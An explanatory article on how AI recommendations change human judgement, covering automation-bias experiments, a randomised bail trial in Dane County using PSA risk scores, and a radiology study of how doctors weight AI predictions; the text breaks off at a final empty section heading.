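# How AI recommendations change human judgement and the final decision

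## The steps between a machine's output and a human decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system produces a prediction or a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. In the United States, federal pretrial officers consult a computed risk assessment of the defendant. Doctors use software that comments on diagnoses and prescriptions, and hiring managers read the results of pre-employment assessments. Developers usually test such systems by how well the output predicts the facts. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) object that this treats a recommendation as if it took effect by itself, when in practice a person reads it first and may follow, ignore or misread it.

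A recommendation is a machine output that names or implies an action, such as "order a biopsy". A score or prediction alone, such as "62% likely to be malignant", provides information but doesn't suggest an action. The decision-maker is the person who sees the output and makes the final decision.

### From a scan to a biopsy

Suppose a doctor opens a chest scan on which software has drawn a box around a small shadow and written "biopsy recommended". The box first changes where she looks and for how long. She may study the shadow more carefully and the rest of the lung less. If there is no box, she may assume the scan is clear. Her attention is most likely to lapse when she has several things to do at once. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people grow complacent about automation when manual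 tasks compete with the automated one, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

In the next step, the doctor updates her belief about whether the shadow is cancerous. Suppose she put the chance of cancer at 20%, based on the image and the patient's history, and the software marks 80% of cancerous shadows and 20% of harmless ones. A mark is then four times as likely on a cancerous shadow as on a harmless one, so it should raise her odds from 1:4 to 4:4, or a 50% chance, provided it carries information she has not already used. Whether her estimate rises that far depends on how accurate she thinks the software is, which may differ from its actual accuracy.

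She still has to weigh the harm of missing a cancer (a) against the harm of a needless biopsy (b). In the yes-or-no choice that McLaughlin and Spiess model, it is best to act once the probability of cancer reaches b / (a + b). If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. She would have ordered the biopsy at her original estimate of 20%, so the software changed her estimate but not her decision. If a miss is only one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 40%, and the same change in her estimate leads her to order a biopsy she would otherwise have skipped.

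The output can also change the consequences a person faces for a decision without changing what they believe. Once "biopsy recommended" is in the patient's record, a doctor who decides against a biopsy will have to explain her decision if she turns out to be wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not regard risk-assessment tools as particularly reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

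The doctor then decides whether to order the biopsy. The patient's outcome depends on that decision and on facts about the patient, some of which the doctor knows but the software lacks. In McLaughlin and Spiess's diagram of this process, the algorithm's information determines the recommendation, the recommendation influences the decision, and the decision influences the outcome. The person's private information affects both the decision and the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess deliberately assume very little about what happens between recommendation and decision, where a single arrow represents attention, belief and the weighing of consequences. Each of these is a possible mediator, a variable through which the output acts on the decision. A sequence of changes in such variables, each causing the next, is a causal pathway.

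The doctor's experience with the software also affects her later decisions. By her two-hundredth scan, she has seen it succeed and fail, and has adjusted how closely she checks it. Her own skill may have changed too, because she has had less practice at finding shadows unprompted and perhaps more at judging those the software points out. Her unaided performance, meaning how well she decides without the software's output, may therefore differ from what it was before she started using it.

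### What the doctor would have done anyway

An AI output influences a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) expresses this comparison in the notation of causal inference. For each scan, a doctor has two potential decisions about whether to order a biopsy. D(1) is her decision if she sees the output, and D(0) is her decision on the same scan if she doesn't. If a biopsy counts as 1 and no biopsy as 0, the effect of the output on that scan's decision is D(1) − D(0). This equals 1 if the output causes a biopsy, −1 if it prevents one, and 0 if she would have made the same decision either way. Nobody can observe both decisions, because she can read the scan for the first time only once.

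An audit that counts how often doctors agree with their software measures only D(1). Suppose our doctor agrees with it in 90 of 100 cases, but would have made decisions matching its recommendations in 88 if they had been hidden. Showing them raised the number of agreements by two, so the high agreement rate isn't evidence of heavy reliance. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in a Wisconsin court, a judge's bail decisions matched the computed recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 69.9% when the judge did not.

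Even the two added agreements are a net figure. The software may have led the doctor to switch to its recommendation in seven cases and away from it in five, which could happen if she distrusts it and looks for reasons to disagree. McLaughlin and Spiess rule this out by assuming monotonicity, which means that a recommendation never moves anyone away from the recommended action. Under that assumption, two extra agreements mean exactly two changed decisions. The assumption makes the analysis much simpler, but it is doubtful where people resent being told what to do by a machine.

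### What a randomised trial leaves open

A single case never reveals its own D(1) − D(0), but a large group of cases can reveal the average. Let Z be 1 when the doctor sees the output and 0 when she does not, and let a coin toss decide which. The two groups of scans then differ only by luck. The average decision in the first group estimates the average of D(1) over all scans, the average in the second estimates the average of D(0), and so

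E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] = E[D(1) − D(0)],

where E stands for the average. This is the total effect of showing the output, with every pathway added together. To extend the comparison from decisions to patients' health, Ben-Michael and colleagues need one further condition, single blinding. In the medical example, the patient must not know whether the doctor saw the output, so that the output can reach the patient's health only through the decision.

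Randomly assigning a machine's output does not show how that output affects people's decisions. Researchers often add a questionnaire, find that people who report more trust in the system also comply with it more, and conclude that trust produced the compliance. But the trial did not randomize trust, and people who trust the system more differ from others in ways that could also explain their compliance.

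Doctors who trust the software more may comply with it more often even if trust has no effect on compliance. In a hypothetical hospital with 50 junior and 50 senior doctors, 80% of the juniors report high trust in the software and 90% comply with a given recommendation. Of the seniors, 20% report high trust and 50% comply. Within each rank, trust makes no difference to compliance. The high-trust group then consists of 40 juniors and 10 seniors, and 82% of them comply. The low-trust group consists of 10 juniors and 40 seniors, and 58% of them comply. The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from inexperience, which raises both trust and compliance, so a campaign to raise trust in this hospital would not change any decisions.

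Experimenters can adjust for a doctor's rank if they record it, but they can't adjust for traits that nobody measured. A more reliable method is to randomly vary the mediator itself, such as trust in the software, while keeping everything else the same. This is harder than hiding a screen, because a message that praises the software to raise trust may also make doctors hurry.

### The flight-simulator experiments

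Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they were documenting what they called automation bias, which means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking or weighing other available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues recount an early experiment, run by Mosier and colleagues in 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. The advice was followed by 75% of the pilots who had this checklist, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The 25% figure matters as much as the 75% because it stands in for D(0), since some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine without any automation.

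*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) divides the mistakes people make when relying on automation into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated instruction even though other information would have contradicted it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. In a simplified flight task, 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.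 Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students knew that the instruments were infallible, so these errors were not sensible deference to a better source. The aid still helped overall in that task, as students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

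The reason the students followed wrong instructions was harder to establish. In a questionnaire after the session, students' belief that the aid improved accuracy correlated at 0.59 with the number of commission errors they made. Trust may have caused the errors, but following the aid for an hour may also have led students to report trusting it. Mosier and colleagues got a similarly ambiguous result when they tested pilots in 1998. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, yet pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps feeling responsible does reduce errors, but the experiment failed to produce that feeling. It is equally possible that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments.

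To address the mediation problem, Skitka then manipulated one link directly by showing people the gauge reading. The errors should disappear if people make them because they never look at the gauges, but persist if people look and discount what they see. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer and gauges indicated faults in different engines, and chose which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of each source varied across 18 versions of the scenario. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable.

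Skitka took this as evidence that the simulator errors came from a failure to check. That is the more likely explanation, but a written scenario also removes the joystick, the time pressure and the effort of looking, and the average hides students who consistently leaned one way or the other. In another scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor and tended to follow whichever source pointed to a shutdown, whether it was the computer or a gauge. The aid in the simulator nearly always recommended an action, so some of the apparent obedience to it may have been a preference for acting.

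Attempts to get people to check had little success. Another of Skitka's experiments found that errors of either kind did not fall with a second crew member, an order to verify every instruction, or the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

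Researchers have since distinguished two kinds of bias, failing to look at contrary evidence and looking at it but discounting it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows an automated cue, or the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence against it. They call it strong automation bias when the person knows of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. The weak form arises at the attention step of the chain and the strong form at the belief step.

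The evidence cited for the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

Their example of the strong form is a pathology study in which Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. The change improved the answer in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38.

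These experts may have been behaving reasonably. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, and an expert who is unsure of a figure has good reason to adopt one from a system with a decent record. But Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. They give the example of a loan officer who mildly doubts his own judgement that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. He defers to the scoring system even though he knows it learned from data with too few such applicants.

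The loan officer is a convincing case because he knows of a specific defect. The pathologists are a less convincing one, because someone who cannot tell beforehand which AI estimates are wrong will spoil some correct answers even under a sensible policy, and 38 against 29 is not a large difference. A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024 gives better evidence that people sometimes set aside their own assessment for a machine's. Among players who had judged their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Whether deferring to the machine in this way counts as bias depends on how good the machine is.

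### Aversion and appreciation

Overreliance means accepting wrong machine advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Only pooled experiments can show how often each occurs. One proposed cause of underreliance is algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Steyvers and Kumar, describes the founding experiment, by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015. Participants who had watched an algorithm perform, including its mistakes, preferred to rely on human judgement even though the algorithm did better on average.

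In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported that people preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's when estimating a person's weight from a photograph or predicting which songs would become popular. This preference, the reverse of algorithm aversion, is now known as algorithm appreciation.

The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations of algorithms, at least for tasks with a measurable answer, and trust them much less after seeing them fail. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people may rightly think less of a machine after it makes an error, without noticing that they would have done no better. They also point out that participants in the 2015 experiment chose only once whether to delegate and never learned the outcome, so the experiment could not show whether people use advice selectively. In 2022, Tejeda and colleagues had people make many such choices. Participants'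 reliance on the AI varied with their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and the AI's overall accuracy, and was close to the best available strategy.

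## A judge given risk scores in randomly chosen cases

Between 2017 and 2019, a bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a computed risk assessment for some arrested people but not others, depending on whether the case number was even or odd. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first randomised trial of how a modern risk score affects judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues published a further analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025.

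The trial measures the total effect that showing the judge risk scores has on decisions with real consequences. It is harder to tell whether a decision was right than in the flight-simulator experiments, where the experimenters knew which engine was on fire, because nobody in a bail court learns how a person would have behaved if the judge had decided differently.

### What the judge saw

At a first appearance hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, a deposit that the arrested person has to pay before leaving jail. Some people given cash bail pay it and go home, and some given a signature bond stay in jail, for example because immigration authorities have asked for them to be held. "Release" below means that the judge chose a signature bond, whether or not the person left jail.

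The risk assessment is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions give it to judges, as Imai, Shin and colleagues note in *Triage Score* (2026). The PSA uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not their race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of new violent crime.

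A separate formula converts these scores into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction adapts the formula to its resources and tolerance of risk. The Dane County formula recommends release if both scores are 4 or lower and there is no violence flag. It recommends large cash bail ($1,000 or more) if the flag is present or either score is 6, and small cash bail in all other cases. For a man who scores 3 for missing court and 5 for new crime, with no flag, it would recommend small cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues merge the two cash categories, so both the recommendation and the decision are either release or cash bail.

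The judge had other evidence in every case, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the county, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record.

Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even, so researchers also know what it recommended in the cases where the judge did not see it. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not control whether the judge saw the PSA in a given case. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, 948 with the PSA shown and 943 with it hidden.

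### Decisions moved in both directions

When the judge could not see the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0, 95% interval roughly 2 to 10 points).

The overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% of cases with the PSA hidden to 25.6% with it shown, so the average of D(1) − D(0) was close to zero. But the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report show that the judge's decisions shifted toward the PSA's recommendations in both directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out in the total. Among people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it on 43% when the recommendation was hidden and 52% when it was shown. Among people for whom the PSA recommended release, the share given cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

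Showing the PSA thus changed who received cash bail more than it changed how many people did. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the judge moved bail towards people who would otherwise have reoffended.

### The outcome that nobody sees

A judge can make two kinds of mistake in this setting. A false negative is a release followed by a new offence. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have reoffended if released. ("Reoffend" here means being recorded for a new offence after the arrest, whether or not the person was guilty of the original charge.)

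Researchers can count false negatives from the records, but not false positives. If the judge demands cash bail and the person stays in jail, the records do not show what that person would have done if released without it. Even for those who pay and leave, the deposit may have changed their behaviour. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study also determines which outcomes researchers can use to evaluate it.

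Comparing reoffending rates among released people does not show how good a judge's decisions are. A judge who released only the ten safest people in every hundred would have a very low reoffending rate but might be detaining dozens of others needlessly.

Random assignment offers a way round this. Let h be the share of all arrested people who would not reoffend if released. In each group, the judge releases some of these people, who are true negatives (TN), and imposes cash bail on the rest, who are false positives (FP). With the subscript 1 for the group in which the judge saw the PSA and 0 for the other group,

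h = TN₁ + FP₁ and h = TN₀ + FP₀.

Because only the case number determined who was in which group, h is the same in both, apart from chance. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁.

Everything on the right-hand side can be observed, since a true negative is a released person who did not reoffend. Each additional harmless person the judge releases is one fewer facing cash bail.

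The following invented counts show the cancellation for 100 cases in each group.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not reoffend (observed) | 55 | 58 |
| Released, reoffended (observed) | 20 | 17 |
| Cash bail, would not have reoffended (unobserved) | 15 | 12 |
| Cash bail, would have reoffended (unobserved) | 10 | 13 |

In this example, 70 people in each group would not have reoffended after release. A researcher does not know this figure and sees only the top two rows and the 25 people given cash bail in each group. Since the number of harmless people released rose from 55 to 58, the number of false positives must have fallen by three. If only 65 people in each group were harmless, the false positives would be 10 and 7 instead of 15 and 12, but the difference would still be three.

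The level of false positives remains unknown. Of every hundred people, at least 58 must be harmless, because that many in one group were released and did not reoffend, and at most 80 can be, because 20 in the other group were released and did. With the PSA hidden, the judge might have been imposing needless bail on anywhere from 3 to 25 people in every hundred. The trial can show whether the PSA made the judge's decisions better or worse, but not how good they were without it.

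To combine the two kinds of mistake, Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false negative a weight of 1 and a false positive a weight of w. In the invented example, showing the PSA reduces the weighted total of mistakes per hundred cases by 3 + 3w. If w is 1, this is the number of wrong decisions avoided.

### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or the overall error rate when the judge saw the PSA. They also found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at knowing when to overrule it, either when it recommended cash bail or when it recommended release.

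The counts in the 2020 draft by Imai and colleagues, which uses a slightly older version of the same data, show roughly how large these effects are. Of people in the PSA-hidden group, 22.4% were released and went on to reoffend, compared with 21.3% in the PSA-shown group. False negatives thus fell by 1.1 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 4.8 to a rise of 2.7). The share released without reoffending rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so by the argument above false positives fell by 0.7 points (from a fall of 5.2 to a rise of 3.8). Together, errors fell by 1.7 points (from a fall of 9.0 to a rise of 5.5). These are simple differences between the groups. The published analysis also adjusts for case characteristics, which may narrow the intervals somewhat.

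Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the intervals look wide compared with the number of decisions that could have changed. If the PSA only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6 decisions in every hundred. The error rate could then have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points if every change was a correction, or risen by at most 5.6 if every change was a mistake. The interval for total errors covers nearly all of that range. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not greatly change this judge's accuracy, but it does not show whether the changed decisions were mostly improvements.

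More data may settle the matter. The trial assigned cases for about 30 months, and the analysis uses arrests from the first 12. Ben-Michael and colleagues say these make up around 40% of the cases enrolled, and they present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings. The documentation for their software, *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, includes the same warning but describes the data as half of the observations and half of the follow-up period.

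### Replacing the judge

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision by itself, but its data give some information about how the PSA would have done alone. Replacing the judge with the PSA would change the decision only in cases where they disagree, and the evidence about those cases depends on which way they disagree.

With the PSA hidden, the judge released about 21 people in every hundred for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. The records show whether these people reoffended, and so whether cash bail would have been unnecessary. The judge also imposed cash bail on about 9 people in every hundred whom the PSA recommended releasing, and we don't know how they would have behaved if released.

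Suppose, as an invented split, that 14 of the 21 did not reoffend and 7 did. Following the PSA would have added 14 false positives and prevented 7 false negatives. It would also have avoided up to 9 needless bails, if none of the other 9 people would have reoffended, so it would have produced at least 5 more false positives than the judge did. The total number of errors could have been from 2 lower to 16 higher, depending on what those 9 people would have done. The data therefore show that following the PSA would lead to more needless bail, but not that it would lead to more mistakes overall.

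Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge did, with no clear difference in false negatives. For new criminal activity, they could conclude that the judge was better only when a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. Below that weight the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA was not demonstrably better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks an avoidable crime is worse than needless bail therefore could not rank the judge and the PSA on this evidence.

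The answer also depends on which outcome counts as misconduct. In an earlier version of the analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that for violent crime the judge did better when a false positive counted at least 0.35 times as much as a false negative. Only about 5% of people were recorded for a new violent offence, so a rule that often recommends cash bail will mostly impose it on people who would not have committed one.

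The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3, an open-source language model that was not part of the trial. They gave it the same inputs that the PSA uses, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose release or cash bail and explain its choice. It would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did, both overall and in every group of arrested people they examined. However, Llama 3 is now several generations old, and it did not receive the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said in court. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do with the full file.

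Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for cases where seeing the PSA would help the judge. The best rule they found was to show it only when the violence flag was present and the other two scores were fairly high. Even this rule would prevent only about one error per hundred cases.

### What counts as a correct decision

All these comparisons treat cash bail as correct whenever the person would have reoffended after release. Imai and colleagues object in *Triage Score* that this ignores what the person would do under cash bail. They distinguish four kinds of people. Some would not reoffend either way, and some would reoffend only if released. Others would reoffend either way, and a few might reoffend only because of cash bail, for instance if it made them lose a job.

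Cash bail prevents a crime only if the person would reoffend without it but not with it. The error rate also counts cash bail as correct for people who would reoffend either way, so a judge could improve on this measure by imposing it on people whose behaviour it cannot change. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for what people would do both with and without cash bail generally requires stronger assumptions. The error rate requires little beyond random assignment, but it covers only part of what a bail decision is meant to achieve.

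### Two assumptions behind the comparison

Cancelling h depends on the earlier condition that the output affects the outcome only through the decision, which here is the choice between release and cash bail. That condition might not hold if the judge told people their scores.

A more serious possibility is that the score may also change the other conditions a judge attaches to release. In Dane County these include monitoring, drug testing and orders to stay away from particular people or places, and the analysis leaves them out. Suppose a high score led the judge to add monitoring to some signature bonds, and this prevented two new offences per hundred cases. In the invented table, 72 people would then stay out of trouble after release when the PSA was shown, against 70 when it was hidden. The true fall in false positives would be one, not three, because two of the additional successes came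 from monitoring rather than from a better choice of whom to release. Researchers could check whether this happened by comparing release conditions in the two groups.

The analysis also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues restrict the analysis to first arrests and cite earlier evidence consistent with the assumption. This keeps the same person from appearing in both groups, but the judge can still learn from the reports. After a few hundred of them, a judge may have a good idea which criminal histories earn a high score, and may use that knowledge when the report is missing. Decisions in the two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the difference between a judge who uses the PSA and one who has never seen it.

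### One judge in one county

According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the same judge made the decisions in both groups. Differences between judges therefore can't explain the results, but the 1,891 cases are evidence about only one person's response to the PSA. A judge who trusts the PSA more, or who is much stricter or more lenient than its recommendations, might respond quite differently.

In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 cases from a related trial in four Utah counties, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. The Dane County judge was generally more lenient than the PSA, but the Utah judges were much harsher than it. When they couldn't see the PSA, they imposed cash bail although it recommended release in 52.7% of all cases. When they could see it, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Decisions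 moved towards the recommendation in both places, but the number of people released changed noticeably only in Utah.

Neither effect is large. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The Dane County results also don't show why the judge's decisions changed. Attention, belief and the consequences of disagreeing with the PSA could each have contributed. Fear of blame for a new offence would most obviously explain the increase in cash bail when the PSA recommended it. But it could also explain the decrease when the PSA recommended release, because a judge who already wanted to release the person would risk less blame by following that recommendation.

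In Dane County the judge received either the whole report or none of it, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. If the judge had received the three scores without the recommendation in some cases, researchers could have measured how much of the change came from the scores and how much from the recommendation.

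## Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

The Dane County trial recorded what the judge decided, but not how likely the judge thought each person was to reoffend. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI predictions to professional radiologists and recorded both their beliefs and their decisions, so the experiment shows what happens at the belief step of the chain. The radiologists read old X-rays and no patient's care depended on their answers, which removed most of the pressure to agree with a machine. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the results in 2023 as a working paper without peer review, and revised the analysis in August 2026.

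### Four versions of the same task

The 227 radiologists read cases from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. They always saw the chest X-ray. In randomly chosen cases they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It uses only the image and predicts the probability of each condition, without making a recommendation.

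For each condition, participants used a slider to rate how likely it was, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most participants (159) saw each patient only once. But to study how a prediction changes a doctor's belief, researchers need that doctor's opinion of the same film with and without the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the films of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read the films of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. This comes as close as an experiment can to observing both D(1) and D(0) for one case. Comparing sessions works only if the radiologists forget their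 earlier readings, and they seem to have done so, since predictions shown in one session did not shift answers towards those predictions in the next.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital used the film and the history to estimate the probability that each patient had each condition. A condition counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%, and "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

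### No average gain from the AI

CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the panel. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their probability and the AI's fell from about 21 percentage points to 17.

Yet the AI's predictions did not bring the radiologists' answers closer to the panel's. With only the film, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 22.6 points away from the panel's verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%. Adding the AI's predictions increased this gap by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4), which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the patient's history reduced it by 0.9 points (standard error 0.4), a small but statistically significant gain. The predictions also added about 6 seconds to a reading that took 154 seconds on average, and the history added about 8.

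The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability was close to zero, but less accurate when it was intermediate. The predictions also helped in cases where a radiologist had been unsure without them, and did harm where the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

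The AI's ranking against radiologists depends heavily on using the outside panel to define the correct answer. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% of radiologists if those opinions came from readings with the history, and 48% if they came from the film alone. By this standard, its predictions also made the radiologists slightly worse on average. This standard favours participants because it includes any mistakes they share, so the outside panel is probably the better guide. Still, the claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists is less secure than the finding that its predictions did not help them.

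### Combining two readings correctly

A Bayesian combines evidence by multiplying odds, as in the earlier example of the marked shadow. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(final odds) = log(odds after the doctor's own reading) + log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the AI would make this prediction if the disease is present, divided by the chance that it would make the same prediction if the disease is absent. The doctor has to calculate this ratio among films that look the same to her as this one, because her own estimate already takes into account what she saw.

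Suppose the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the film. The doctor reads it as four-to-one evidence of disease, and so does the AI. If both rely on exactly the same features, the AI's reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 given what the doctor saw, so it adds nothing and the odds stay at 4:1, an 80% probability of disease. If the AI had used entirely separate evidence, the odds would be 4 × 4 = 16:1, or 94%. Suppose also that the treatment is risky enough to be worth giving only above 90%. Treating evidence from a shared source as independent is called correlation neglect, and a doctor who makes this mistake will give the treatment even though the evidence supports only 80%.

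To measure how far radiologists depart from the Bayesian answer, Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each term:

log(reported odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction).

A Bayesian has b = d = 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to her own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A radiologist with correlation neglect uses the wrong likelihood ratio, the one that would be right for someone who had never seen the film.

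In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists make both errors, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. In the example above, the two errors nearly cancel. The doctor's own reading multiplies the odds by 4^0.88, or about 3.4, and the AI's reading multiplies them by 4^0.26, or about 1.4. The resulting odds of 4.9:1 correspond to a probability of 83%, close to the correct 80% and safely below the threshold. If someone persuaded this doctor to give the AI full weight without also teaching her that the readings overlap, her estimate would rise above 90% and she would choose the wrong treatment.

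### How the data separate the two errors

Underweighting the AI's prediction cannot by itself make a doctor's decision worse if she gives her own reading its proper weight. She adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If this smaller adjustment takes her across a treatment threshold, the full adjustment would have done so too. If underweighting were the only error, predictions would help a little in every range, so it cannot explain why predictions in the middle range do harm.

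Correlation neglect can explain this because it can move a belief in the wrong direction. For example, if a condition affects 15% of patients, an AI prediction of 30% is a reason to worry for someone who knows nothing else about the patient. But a doctor may have already put the probability at 60%, and the AI may usually give about 50% for films that look this suspicious to her. A prediction of 30% is then lower than she should expect, so it should reduce her estimate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she instead raises her estimate to 78% at full weight, and still raises it to 64% with the weights estimated for the radiologists.

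Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern by estimating what a Bayesian would have concluded in each case. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the probabilities each radiologist gave without seeing those predictions. For each reading, they compared the Bayesian update with that of someone who treats the AI as independent, and they sorted the readings by the result. The table shows, in percentage points, how seeing the AI's predictions changed the radiologists' distance from the panel's verdict. Negative numbers are improvements.

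| Update if the AI is treated as independent | Share of readings | Observed change | Predicted from underweighting alone | Predicted from both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −6.0 | +2.3 |
| Right direction, larger than the Bayesian update | 52.4% | +3.2 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Right direction, no larger than the Bayesian update | 25.1% | −9.5 | −14.3 | −1.8 |

Only the model with both errors predicts harm in the first row, where the radiologists actually got worse. Its predictions have the right sign in every row, but those in the last row are far too small. The model is better at explaining when the AI helps or hurts than at explaining the size of the effect.

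The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after calibrating the radiologists' answers, which means replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency of disease among cases given that probability. Correlation neglect still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. Most of the radiologists' apparent preference for their own judgement disappeared, so that preference may partly reflect how they use a probability slider.

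Both estimates also assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities reflect all the evidence in the film that she and the AI both used. If the probabilities leave some of it out, the Bayesian benchmark is wrong too.

Agarwal and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that radiologists who fear legal liability let an AI raise their suspicions but never lower them. Participants did lower their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI gave a probability near zero.

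We cannot tell from the experiment whether people combined the evidence badly or combined it well from false beliefs about the AI. They probably weren't mistaken about what the AI's prediction was based on, because before starting, every participant had to answer correctly that it used the X-ray and not the patient's history. On average, they still answered as if the prediction were a separate source from the X-ray they were looking at. Misunderstanding how a prediction was produced is a different mistake, which can mislead even a doctor who combines the evidence correctly.

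### When overlap makes help harmful

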